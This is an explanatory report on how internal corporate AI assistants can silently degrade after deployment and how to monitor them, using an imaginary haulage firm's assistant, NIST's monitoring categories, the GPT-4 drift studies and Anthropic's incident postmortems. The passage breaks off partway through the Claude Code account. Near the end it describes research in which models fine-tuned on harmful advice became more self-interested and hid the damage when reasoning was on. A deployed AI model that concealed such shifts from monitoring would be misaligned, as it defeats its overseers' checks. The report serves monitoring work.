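# Monitoring Internal Corporate AI Assistants for Behavioral Change After Deployment

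## Internal AI assistants and what can change in them

An internal AI assistant is software that an organization's staff use to answer policy questions, search documents, write code or draft text. It runs on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage one fragment at a time. Organizations commonly rent the model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and send each request to the provider's computers.

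Monitoring a deployed assistant means measuring whether it still does the job it did at launch. Its answers can change even when the company's engineers change nothing, because the answers depend on documents, settings and models that other people control. Some changes improve the answers, but others cause silent degradation, a loss of usefulness or reliability that triggers no error, outage or public incident.

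Calder Freight, an imaginary haulage firm with 1,400 employees, has an assistant called Ask Calder. A software vendor supplies the chat window and the document search, Calder's IT team configures them, and a model provider runs the language model. A warehouse planner types, "How many weeks of paid parental leave do I get, and how many have I left?" The company raised the allowance from 16 weeks to 18 in January, and the planner has taken six, so the right answer is 18 weeks, with 12 left.

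### From the question to the prompt

An assistant's performance can change because its users change. When Ask Calder launched, office staff wrote it full sentences about expenses. A year later, drivers type four-word messages on their phones between deliveries. Nobody controls or announces this shift, and the assistant may handle the shorter messages worse even though none of its parts have changed.

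Before the question reaches the model, it passes through the harness, which is everything around the model that shapes its answers: instructions, settings, memory of earlier conversation, document search and tools. The harness adds a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions such as "answer only from company documents and name the document", in front of the question. The vendor wrote most of Ask Calder's system prompt, and Calder's IT team added a few lines. Either can edit it at any time. The vendor may mention an edit in release notes, which an IT administrator may read, but employees are not told. If somebody adds "keep answers short", the assistant may tell the planner the number of weeks of leave but omit the condition that leave requires a year of service. *AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026), a testing strategy from the consultancy Thoughtworks, gives the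 example of a prompt edit that improves 90% of cases and harms some of the rest.

The model wasn't trained on Calder's handbook, so the harness next finds relevant passages and pastes them into the request, a step called document retrieval. A second, smaller model, called an embedding model, has already converted every passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings have similar lists. It converts the planner's question in the same way, and the harness picks the passages whose lists are closest to the question's list.

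Several things can go wrong with document retrieval, most of them under the employer's control. The HR department may upload a new handbook and leave the old one in the folder, so that searches return passages giving both 16 weeks and 18 weeks. HR has little reason to tell whoever maintains the assistant about the upload. The overnight job that indexes new files may also stop running. The embedding model usually belongs to an outside provider, which may retire it. Google announced on December 3, 2025 that it would shut down text-embedding-004 six weeks later. A company that relied on that model had to convert its whole document collection with another one, because the lists of numbers produced by two embedding models are not comparable. Afterwards, the same question could retrieve different passages.

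Badagi and colleagues point out that retrieval and writing can fail separately. If the search returns the old handbook, the model will write a fluent answer of 16 weeks and cite a real document. Even with the new handbook, it can misread the passage or add a condition that is not in it. Readers cannot tell from the answer alone whether retrieval or writing failed, and a correct answer does not prove that the search found the right page.

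### Aliases, pinned versions and the provider's endpoint

The harness now sends the whole bundle to an endpoint, the address where the provider accepts requests for a named model. The name can be a pinned version, which refers to one fixed model, or an alias, which the provider can move from one model to another. If the provider moves an alias that Calder uses, a different model answers Calder's request even though the request hasn't changed.

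Providers often change which model an alias points to. OpenAI's *Changelog* has six entries for the alias "chat-latest" between May 5 and November 24, 2026, and OpenAI recommends its numbered models for production use instead. Google moved "gemini-flash-latest" to a new model in January and again in May. It switches its "latest" aliases at every release and promises two weeks' notice by email only for breaking changes, a limit that was not in the promise earlier in 2026. A switch to a model that summarizes leave policy a little less carefully probably wouldn't count as a breaking change.

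Pinning an assistant to a named model only partly prevents changes. Google says its "stable" models "usually don't change". It released Gemini 3.7 Flash for general use on August 13, 2026 and deprecated it eight weeks later. From then on, according to Google's release notes, requests for 3.7 Flash were automatically sent to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so companies that had pinned 3.7 got a different model without seeing an error.

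Anthropic makes a firmer promise in *Model IDs and versioning*, which is never to update the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) behind an existing model ID. The names can still mislead, because "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the most recent dated version, while the similar-looking "claude-sonnet-4-6" is pinned. Even when the weights are fixed, Anthropic can change the software that routes requests, the safety classifiers that screen them and the logic that selects words. It describes the resulting differences as occasional and minor, and names an infrastructure update as the most likely cause when a stable model ID starts behaving differently.

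OpenAI has made such changes without renaming the models. On September 25, 2026, it fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, released three days earlier, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. In February, it changed the software that runs GPT-5.2, making the model about 40% faster with the same weights. Default settings can also change unexpectedly between versions. GPT-5 reasoned at a medium level before answering by default, while GPT-5.1 did not reason unless the customer turned reasoning on. An employer that left the setting blank when upgrading from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 would have turned reasoning off without meaning to.

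Employers that use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud can choose among three upgrade policies for standard deployments: upgrade when a new default version appears, upgrade when the current version expires, or never upgrade automatically. Under the third policy, the assistant stops working when the model retires. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default. It emails retirement notices to the subscription's owners and contributors, who at Calder might be one engineer in IT or someone at the vendor.

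Microsoft also sells a model router, which picks a model for each request from a pool. In the summer of 2026 it added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 family to the pool and dropped four older models. InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) reported that customers on the default configuration got the new pool without redeploying anything, while customers who had chosen their own subset of models got no additions. Microsoft's documentation ties each router version to a fixed set of models and lets customers choose automatic updates at deployment, so a customer needs to check which arrangement applies. The engineer Christos Panagiotidis, quoted by InfoQ, said, "API stability and behavioral stability are different things." The router names the selected model in every response, so a company that logs this field can later check which model answered each request.

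### Tools and the answer

The planner's remaining leave isn't in any handbook, so the model has to get it from the HR system. The model writes a tool request for the lookup, the harness runs it and returns the result, and the model finishes its answer. The HR system belongs to a different team or vendor. Suppose an update makes it subtract booked leave as well as leave already taken. The planner has two weeks booked for the autumn, so Ask Calder now reports 10 weeks left instead of 12. The lookup still succeeds and the number looks reasonable, so the change is easy to miss.

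Some tool changes are easier to catch. When Google replaced its Antigravity agent in September 2026, it renamed the built-in tools for reading and editing files. A program that still expected the old names would probably have failed immediately.

Finally, the harness formats the answer, adds a link to the source and displays it. The vendor controls this step. If a redesign moves the source links behind a button, the text of the answers stays the same, but fewer employees will check them against the handbook.

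### Why the same request can give different answers

Two planners can ask Ask Calder the same question a minute apart and read different replies, with no change to any part of the system. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature, T, governs the draw. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

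exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

With only two candidate tokens, scoring 2 and 1, the model picks the first about 73% of the time at T = 1 and about 88% at T = 0.5. That share approaches 100% as T approaches zero, and "temperature zero" in practice means always taking the top-scoring token.

That should make answers repeatable, but on a provider's servers it often does not. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which numbers are added can alter the last digits of the sum. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 and 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) differ in the sixteenth decimal place. The same calculation in the same order gives the same result, but *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that the order can change on a server. Servers process many customers' requests together in batches, and a different batch size can lead the software to add numbers in a different order, which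 shifts the tokens' scores very slightly. When two tokens almost tie, this can change which one is chosen, and because each token depends on those before it, the rest of the answer can change too. Willison (2025) quotes Thinking Machines Lab, the company that worked this out, as saying that varying server load is the main reason nearly all such endpoints give varying answers.

The size of the effect depends on the setup. *GYROval* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature zero on a large open model and got 80 different completions. When the lab used software whose results don't depend on the batch, all 1,000 matched. That software reduces a server's throughput by about a third, and providers do not guarantee repeatable outputs on the endpoints they host. In a smaller test, *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through the open model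 Qwen3-8B, alone and in four kinds of batch. Only the batch of eight gave a different output, starting at the 58th token. A test of one prompt shows that batching can change an answer, but not how often it does. Customers are also losing control over the temperature setting. OpenAI does not accept custom values for GPT-6 Astra, and Google deprecated the parameter in July 2026.

Behavioral change means a shift in the distribution of outputs for the same kind of request. If Ask Calder mentions the year-of-service condition in 90 of 100 answers in March and in 60 of 100 in June, its behavior has changed. A single answer without the condition is weak evidence of change because it could have come from either month.

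### What uptime, latency and error counts leave out

Calder's IT team has a dashboard for Ask Calder that shows the share of time the service was available (uptime), the seconds each answer took (latency) and the number of requests that failed. None of these measures whether an answer is correct. The dashboard would count an answer of 16 weeks and an answer of 18 weeks as equally successful requests, and a faster but less careful model would improve the latency figure. Badagi and colleagues point out that standard monitoring registers a successful response even when the content is wrong or invented.

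The American standards agency NIST draws a similar line in Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a document also known as NIST AI 800-4. They define "post-deployment" as the period after a system goes into at least partial working operation, and "monitoring" as any type of measurement, continuous or not. Their scope is the system and the components that interact with it directly, which leaves out wider matters such as how fast AI spreads through the economy. They sort the work into six categories:

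| Category | What it measures | The question at Calder |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Does Ask Calder still give 18 weeks? |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent | Does it respond, and how fast? |
| Human factors | How people and the system interact; quality and transparency | Do planners find the answers useful, and can they see the source? |
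| Security | Exposure to attack and misuse | Can someone extract a colleague's leave record? |
| Compliance | Adherence to laws, standards and rules | Does its use of leave records meet privacy law? |
| Large-scale impacts | Wide effects on people | What follows if most employers use such tools? |

Silent degradation falls mainly under functionality and human factors, while the IT dashboard covers the operational row.

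Rao and colleagues built the categories from a review that began with 23 papers and grew to 87, and from three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside experts and one for 157 members of a NIST consortium. Nobody recorded the workshops. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks from notes, chat logs and shared documents, revising the categories as they went. Their work is good evidence of what practitioners find hard, including weak incentives to monitor at all, but it does not measure how often deployed systems get worse. On functionality, participants worried more about how to monitor than about what to monitor. They lacked reliable sets of correct answers, and they asked whether anyone had established a baseline of earlier measurements to compare with current behavior. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than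 of the literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected the subject.

### How an internal tool's failures differ from a public product's

When a public chatbot gets worse, millions of people can notice. Some post examples, and journalists and hobbyists run tests, as happened when the answers of Anthropic's Claude models deteriorated in 2025. Ask Calder has 1,400 possible users. If four of them ask about parental leave on a typical working day, or 80 in a month, and the share of wrong answers rises from 5% to 15%, the number of wrong answers would rise from four a month to 12. Those 12 answers would go to a dozen people in different depots who have no reason to discuss them with each other.

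Outsiders cannot help monitor the tool because they have no access to it. Calder also cannot learn much from the vendor's other customers, because their documents and settings differ from its own. One participant in the workshops held by Rao and colleagues complained that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. News outlets will not report that an assistant gave an employee at a haulage firm the wrong leave balance.

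Colleagues also correct the assistant's mistakes before anyone records them. The planner reads "16 weeks", thinks it sounds low and asks someone in HR, who says 18. The planner takes the right amount of leave, HR loses five minutes, and neither of them tells IT because they consider the problem solved. After a few such episodes, the planner may stop using Ask Calder for leave questions, or ask a public chatbot from a personal account instead. Workshop participants described this use of public chatbots as a real obstacle to monitoring inside companies. Asking employees directly recovers only part of the missing information. Participants expected people to ignore pop-up surveys, or only the unhappy to answer them.

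## What counts as silent degradation

Suppose the planner does write to IT to say, "Ask Calder has got worse." The provider may have changed the model, but Calder may also have changed a policy without updating the document, or the planner may have started asking harder questions. In the last two cases the assistant behaves exactly as it did at launch, so searching the software for changes would find nothing.

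### Two definitions

Behavioral change is a shift in the distribution of outputs. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) defines the opposite, stability, as an endpoint's responses keeping the same distribution while the prompts and visible settings stay fixed.

*Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025) defines "behavior drift" more broadly, as any different output to the same prompt, whether random sampling or an undocumented update caused it. By that definition, nearly every assistant drifts constantly in normal use. Only disagreement beyond the usual variation between runs of the same version is evidence of behavioral change. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured both kinds of disagreement by putting opinion-survey questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5.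 Two runs of the March version disagreed on 2.8% of answers and two runs of the June version on 7.0%, but 27% of the opinions changed between March and June.

Silent degradation is a loss of usefulness, which depends on what the employee needs as well as on what the assistant writes. For a need n, such as finding out how much leave remains, the chance of getting an answer that meets it is

V(n) = Σₓ Q(x | n) Σᵧ P(y | x) · u(n, y).

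Q(x | n) is the share of people with need n who phrase it as request x. P(y | x) is the probability that the assistant answers x with y, and u(n, y) is 1 if y meets the need and 0 otherwise. Behavioral change is a change in P, and degradation is a fall in V for some need.

V can fall because Q or u changed while P stayed the same, and P can change without lowering V. Suppose Ask Calder correctly answers 95% of leave questions written as full sentences and 75% of those written as four-word messages. If 70% of employees write full sentences, V is 0.89. If that share drops to 30%, V drops to 0.81, even though the assistant answers each kind of message as it did before.

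How far V must fall before anyone should act is a separate decision. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops wanted organizations to set "deviation thresholds" for this after establishing a baseline.

Whether a failure is silent depends partly on what the organization measures. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) calls a failure invisible when every measurement in use could also have come from a healthy system. Bajaj separates failures that no available signal could reveal from those that a known check would catch if it were in use. Ask Calder's wrong leave allowance is the second kind, since anyone could compare the answer with the handbook. Even a measure of correctness can miss other losses. In an experiment in *Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (2026), accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 while the variety of the system's outputs collapsed.

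### Five reasons people say "it got worse"

The planner's complaint could have any of five causes, and more than one can be at work at the same time.

| What changed | Example at Calder | Answers to an identical request |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The provider moves an alias to a model that summarizes policy less fully | Change |
| The harness | The vendor adds "keep answers short" to the system prompt | Change |
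| The questions | Drivers start sending four-word messages | Stay the same |
| The world | Finance lowers the hotel limit and nobody updates the document | Stay the same, but are now wrong |
| Expectations | A planner who once liked any fluent summary now notices its gaps | Stay the same, and are as good as before |

The cause of a wrong answer can't be identified from the answer alone. Bajaj notes that outdated documents and an unannounced provider update can both appear as "the LLM produced wrong output", though they need different fixes.

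*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) uses terms from older work on machine learning for two of the causes. "Data drift" means that the inputs change, as when staff ask different questions, and "concept drift" means that the right output for a given input changes because the world has changed. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) studies data drift in language models by comparing the prompts that users send after deployment with the prompts in the model's training data. An employer would usually care more about how current prompts differ from those its own staff sent at launch, when somebody last checked that the assistant worked.

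Changed expectations are the hardest cause to establish, because a user's expectations can change when nothing else does. When people complained in 2023 that GPT-4 was declining, Willison (2023) thought it more likely that they were seeing more of its flaws "now that the novelty has worn off". That is plausible, but he offered no measurements of users to support it. Expectations can also fall. Staff who learn to put up with bad answers may stop complaining, so steady satisfaction doesn't prove steady quality. One workshop participant quoted by Rao and colleagues asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning how people change their behavior as they use these systems.

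A change in expectations is also different from a change in needs. If auditors start requiring a page reference for every expense claim, an answer without one becomes less useful. The world has changed, even if the planner describes it in the same words.

### Hard cases

Calder's finance department cuts the hotel limit from £120 a night to £95, and Ask Calder goes on answering £120. Its behavior hasn't changed, but the answer is now wrong, so this is silent degradation. A test that compares today's answers with last month's would detect no problem, and would raise an alarm if the assistant correctly switched to £95. If finance never published the new limit, only the world changed. If finance did publish it but the overnight indexing job had stopped, the harness changed too, because the job was running at launch.

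A better model can also make a workflow worse. Suppose a payroll clerk asks Ask Calder for a table of overtime hours and pastes the reply into a spreadsheet import. A new model computes the hours more accurately but adds a polite sentence above the table, and the import fails. Chen and colleagues recorded a real case. They gave GPT-4 50 programming problems, asked for "the code only" and sent each reply straight to an automatic judge. The share that ran and passed fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, largely because the June version wrapped its code in formatting marks. Once they stripped out the extra text, the June version passed 70% and the March version still passed 52%, so the code itself had improved.

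The opposite happened in another of their tests, where GPT-4 answered questions by searching Wikipedia through a software agent. The March version got 1.2% of answers exactly right, and the June version got 37.8%. In at least one case, the March version had found the correct answer but written it in a form the agent couldn't read. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark built from production tasks, also lists a reasonable analysis in an unusable format as a type of failure.

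Usefulness therefore depends partly on what happens to the answer next. The clerk's problem is also silent if the import skips the row it can't read, because the payroll is then wrong and nobody has a reason to check. If the import stops with an error message instead, somebody will look into it.

An assistant's overall success rate can also fall when practiced users bring it new, harder needs, perhaps because it has served them well. Suppose Ask Calder handles 90% of routine requests well and 60% of hard ones, and hard requests grow from a fifth of the total to half. Its overall success rate falls from 84% to 75%, but no employee has a worse chance with any given request than before. This isn't degradation, because V hasn't fallen for any need.

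The tasks employees give an internal assistant can change within months. In *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic analyzed 200,000 transcripts of its staff using its coding assistant, Claude Code, in February and August 2025. Estimated task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and the share of transcripts that involved building new features rose from 14.3% to 36.9%. Better models may have encouraged the harder tasks, so the shift in tasks may not have been independent of changes in the assistant.

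Practice may also improve results. Anthropic's *Economic Index* report on learning curves (2026) compared customers who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer ones. The longer-standing customers brought harder tasks, but their conversations succeeded about five percentage points more often. Within the same narrow type of task, the difference was about three points. Claude judged whether the conversations succeeded, and the data left out people who had given up on the product. Despite these limitations, the result is a reason not to assume that harder questions must explain a falling success rate among experienced staff.

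An average can also hide a failure. Suppose office staff send 80% of requests and depot staff 20%, and Ask Calder serves both groups well 90% of the time. A new model raises the office figure to 95% and lowers the depot figure to 70%. The overall rate is still 90%, but depot staff now get three times as many bad answers. This counts as silent degradation for them because V is defined for each need separately. The danger is greater where departments use the tool for different work. At Anthropic, 48.9% of the security team's use of Claude Code was for understanding existing code, while 54.6% of the pre-training team's was for building new features, so a model that got worse at explaining code would mostly hurt the security team.

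Measured results show the same masking. GPT-4's score on a set of American medical licensing questions fell from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. These figures imply that between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions went from right to wrong, with new correct answers offsetting any losses above 4.2%. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports a similar effect in two small open models that were fine-tuned (trained further) on harmful advice. Both became more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests, but a single overall score across all the test questions would not have shown these changes.

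### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In their best-known test, Chen and colleagues asked the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and told them to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average reply shrank from 821 characters to about four. For example, the March version of GPT-4 listed the steps of a primality check and correctly answered that 17077 is prime, while the June version just wrote "No".

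Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less intelligent, but Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was "very difficult to say, in general" whether either model was getting better or worse.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected more specifically in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (2023) that all 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. They ran the same test on 500 composite numbers, choosing only products of two primes with no factor below 30 so that the last digit wouldn't reveal the answer. The March version of GPT-4 nearly always called these numbers prime, and the June version nearly always called them composite. GPT-3.5 had switched in the opposite direction. The transcripts also showed the March version listing the divisors it needed to try and then giving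 an answer without trying them. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that all four versions were guessing and that only the default guess had changed.

Chen and colleagues later added 500 randomly chosen composites to their test, and GPT-4 scored 84.0% in March and 51.1% in June. The March score is weak evidence that GPT-4 could test for primes, so the objection about lost ability still stands. To reach 84.0%, the March version must have recognized about 70% of the composites, but random composites are easier than the ones Narayanan and Kapoor chose. Between 1,000 and 20,000, the range of the primes in the test, about two thirds of composites end in an even digit or a 5. A model that answered "prime" unless the number ended in one of those digits would score about 84% on a set of half primes and half composites from that range, though this doesn't prove that GPT-4 worked this way.

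It is less reassuring to an employer whose workflow depended on the March version. By June, the instruction to think step by step no longer had much effect, which Narayanan and Kapoor confirmed for the prime test. In a second arithmetic task, counting "happy numbers" (numbers that reach 1 when one repeatedly sums the squares of their digits), the instruction raised GPT-4's accuracy from 27.0% to 83.6% in March but only from 32.0% to 35.2% in June.

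Small format changes also did damage. When Chen and colleagues told GPT-4 to answer yes or no inside square brackets, the March version complied 99.5% of the time and the June version 0.5%. The June version used the brackets but capitalized the first letter of the answer. A person would hardly notice the capital, but a program searching for the lower-case word would not find it.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept this point. They write that a change in behavior and a loss of capability can affect users in very similar ways, and that software built on a model may break. In a talk that October, they said that slightly different prompts were needed to bring out the capability (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). An employer can adjust its prompts only after noticing that the old ones have stopped working.

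### Whether to monitor behavior or capability

The dispute suggests an argument about what an organization should monitor:

1. Employees benefit from the answers they actually get, not from answers the model could give to a better prompt.
2. Those answers can get worse while the model's abilities stay the same.
3. General tests of ability use other tasks and prompts, so they can miss the loss.
4. An organization can sample its own assistant's answers directly, but it can only infer ability by trying many prompts.
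5. It should therefore monitor behavior, not capability.

GPT-4's replies in June 2023 are good evidence that a model's answers can get worse without a loss of ability. General tests are also a poor guide to how a model will perform in a particular workplace. Badagi and colleagues give the example of a model that ranks first on coding benchmarks but keeps breaking a financial firm's formatting rules.

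Ask Calder's behavior did not change when it kept quoting the old hotel limit, so an organization that watched only for changes in behavior would have missed the error. The organization has to judge the answers against current facts and needs.

Monitoring only the current configuration can also miss a problem. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model that can reason before it answers, on medical advice and varied the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model's answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. A company that tested only with reasoning on would see nothing wrong until somebody switched it off to save money. Kaplan caused this change deliberately in a small model, so the experiment doesn't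 show how often provider updates cause similar changes, but it is a reason to test a new configuration before switching to it.

Capability also matters once something has gone wrong. IT can rewrite the prompt if the model can still do the task, but otherwise Calder needs a different model. Narayanan and Kapoor expected capabilities to stay largely the same because a provider fine-tunes a model often but never repeats the expensive first stage of training. That reasoning covers updates to one underlying model, but not an alias that switches to another model. The argument therefore supports routinely monitoring the assistant's answers, but not ignoring capability when choosing a model, changing a setting or looking for a repair.

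### Sudden, intermittent and slow change

A sudden change happens at once and then persists, as when a provider moves an alias. *ChatLog* (2023), which tracked ChatGPT's scores over several months, found this pattern, with notable changes from March to April and from June to July. On a reading-comprehension test, the score fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions, so their results also describe a step rather than a gradual decline.

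An intermittent change comes and goes. If one of ten servers behind Ask Calder holds an old copy of the handbook, about one leave question in ten gets the old allowance. The planner who reports it may get the right answer on the second try, and IT may fail to reproduce the fault. Some endpoints keep changing. Leshin and colleagues repeatedly sampled the open model Kimi-K2 from several hosting companies in November 2025. They detected a change in nearly every check at one host, DeepInfra, but none at the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot.

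Slow drift accumulates in steps too small to stand out from one measurement to the next, so employees can't identify a day when the assistant got worse. For example, if an assistant answers from a 400-page handbook, and four pages go out of date each month and nobody revises them, 1% of the pages are wrong after one month and 12% after a year.

Slow drift is easy to confuse with a sudden change that takes a long time to detect. When Leshin and colleagues lowered a test model's temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 in a single step, their monitor took 18 hourly checks to detect it. It found larger changes, such as a different model family, at the next check. A sudden change can also look gradual in an average. If Calder's vendor moves a tenth of employees to a worse model each week, each employee's assistant changes overnight, but the company-wide success rate falls gradually over ten weeks.

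## Documented cases and estimates of how common it is

The two best-documented cases of a deployed assistant quietly getting worse come from Anthropic, which published a technical account of each. In August and September 2025, faults in the software that runs its Claude models degraded some of their answers. In March and April 2026, three changes to the harness of its coding assistant, Claude Code, made the assistant worse. Anthropic attributed neither decline to a change in a model's weights.

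### Three infrastructure bugs, August and September 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) explains why, for several weeks, Claude did not give all customers equally good answers. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made or designed by Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and sells access through its own API (the interface that customers' programs call) and two cloud services, Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI. Answers are supposed to be equally good whichever chip or service a customer's request goes through.

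On August 5, 2025, Anthropic's routing software began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. Ordinary short requests got worse answers there. The error initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads traffic across servers, sent more short requests to those servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. About 30% of Claude Code users in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

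The routing was also "sticky", meaning that if a wrong server answered one request, it usually got the follow-ups too. This concentrated misrouted requests in fewer conversations. If 16% of requests went to the wrong server and each request were routed independently, about 83% of ten-request conversations would include at least one misrouted request. If every conversation stayed with its first server, only 16% would be affected, but all of their requests would be misrouted. That helps explain why Anthropic received contradictory reports, with some users complaining while others saw normal performance.

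The second fault had more obvious symptoms. On August 25, Anthropic deployed a wrong setting to servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. Those servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Some people who asked a question in English found Thai or Chinese characters in the middle of the answer, and some code had clear syntax errors. The fault affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

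The third fault was in the step that picks each token. Before drawing a token at random, Anthropic's software keeps only the most likely candidates, typically up to a combined probability of 99% or 99.9%. It used a fast approximate ranking to find them, and under some conditions this ranking dropped the most likely token, though it was supposed to make mistakes only about the least likely ones. Suppose a model reading Calder's handbook gives "eighteen" a probability of 97%, "sixteen" 2% and everything else 1%. If the ranking drops "eighteen", the software will choose "sixteen" about two times in three.

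An earlier workaround had hidden this fault in the approximate ranking. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes lost the most likely token at temperature zero, and engineers added the workaround. The token was lost because of a rounding mismatch. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could rank different tokens first. In late August 2025, engineers fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they believed they no longer needed, and this exposed the ranking fault. The fault appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. It could also come and go depending on whether an engineer had debugging tools switched on.

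Anthropic reversed this change for Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and for Opus 3 on September 12. It never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway, then switched to an exact ranking, which was slightly less efficient. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), illustrates how uncertain the diagnosis was at the time. On September 9, the company announced that it had found and resolved two issues, and three days later it added that the second had also affected Opus 3.

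### Why Anthropic took weeks to find them

Users started complaining in early August. Anthropic found the first complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback, and it opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

Anthropic routinely checked Claude with benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company wrote that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A coding model that makes a syntax error may fix it after the program fails to run and still pass the test, so the score doesn't reflect the user's longer wait and perhaps reduced confidence.

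The fault was probably also harder to detect because most requests still went to correct servers. Suppose a model gets 80% of a 500-question test right on a correct server and 60% on a wrong one. If 0.8% of the questions go to wrong servers, the expected score falls by 0.16 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.8 points. At 16%, the expected score falls by 3.2 points, which is still less than twice the noise. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. It also promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch faults like the routing error. Its earlier tests may often have bypassed the faulty router.

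Privacy controls slowed the investigation. Anthropic limits how and when engineers can read users' conversations, particularly those not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't look at the bad answers they needed to reproduce. The three faults also overlapped and produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, which made the complaints look like random deterioration. Negative reports jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change because the change was routine.

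InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software engineer Mike Hearn, who was struck by "the apparent absence of unit tests", which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. Such a test might have caught the ranking fault, since the right answer is exact and easy to compute. It would have helped less with the routing error, where each server worked as configured and only the combination was wrong. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, the company identified the problems only after numerous community reports.

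Anthropic had faced similar complaints about Claude 3 in April 2024. Its employee Jason Clinton replied that every server loaded the same frozen model file and ran the same software, and added, "We don't see anywhere where drift could happen" (quoted in Willison, 2024). That may well have been right about Claude 3, but all three faults in 2025 were in the software around the model file.

### Three harness changes in Claude Code, March and April 2026

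The second case is closer to that of a company that builds an assistant on a rented model, because the fault was in the harness and the API kept working properly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traces the complaints about Claude Code to three changes, which also affected the related products Claude Cowork and the Agent SDK.

The first was a deliberate trade-off. Claude models can reason before they answer, and an effort setting controls how much. When Opus 4.6 arrived in Claude Code in February, it defaulted to high effort, and some users found that it occasionally thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default to medium. (Claude Code's lead, posting on Hacker News as bcherny, gave the date as March 3.) In internal tests, medium effort had produced slightly worse results and much shorter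 waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change to users in a dialog box.

Users soon said that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and a more visible effort selector, but most people stayed on the medium default, and Anthropic restored the higher default on April 7. Its tests had detected a small loss, but it misjudged how much users would mind. Although Anthropic announced the change on screen, many users who noticed worse answers may not have connected them with the setting.

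The second change introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer to its reasoning for an edit or tool call. On March 26, Anthropic shipped a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour away. Instead, the code repeated the deletion on every turn for the rest of the session. The model kept working with only its latest block of reasoning, and if the user sent a message while it was using a tool, it lost the reasoning behind that step too.

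Users reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices. The repeated deletion also caused misses in the cache that makes successive requests cheaper, and Anthropic believes this is why some people's usage allowances ran out faster than expected.

The bug passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and the staff's own use of the product, partly because it affected only sessions that had been left idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce. One ran on servers for internal users only. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning and happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers didn't see it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, and Anthropic released a fix on April 10.

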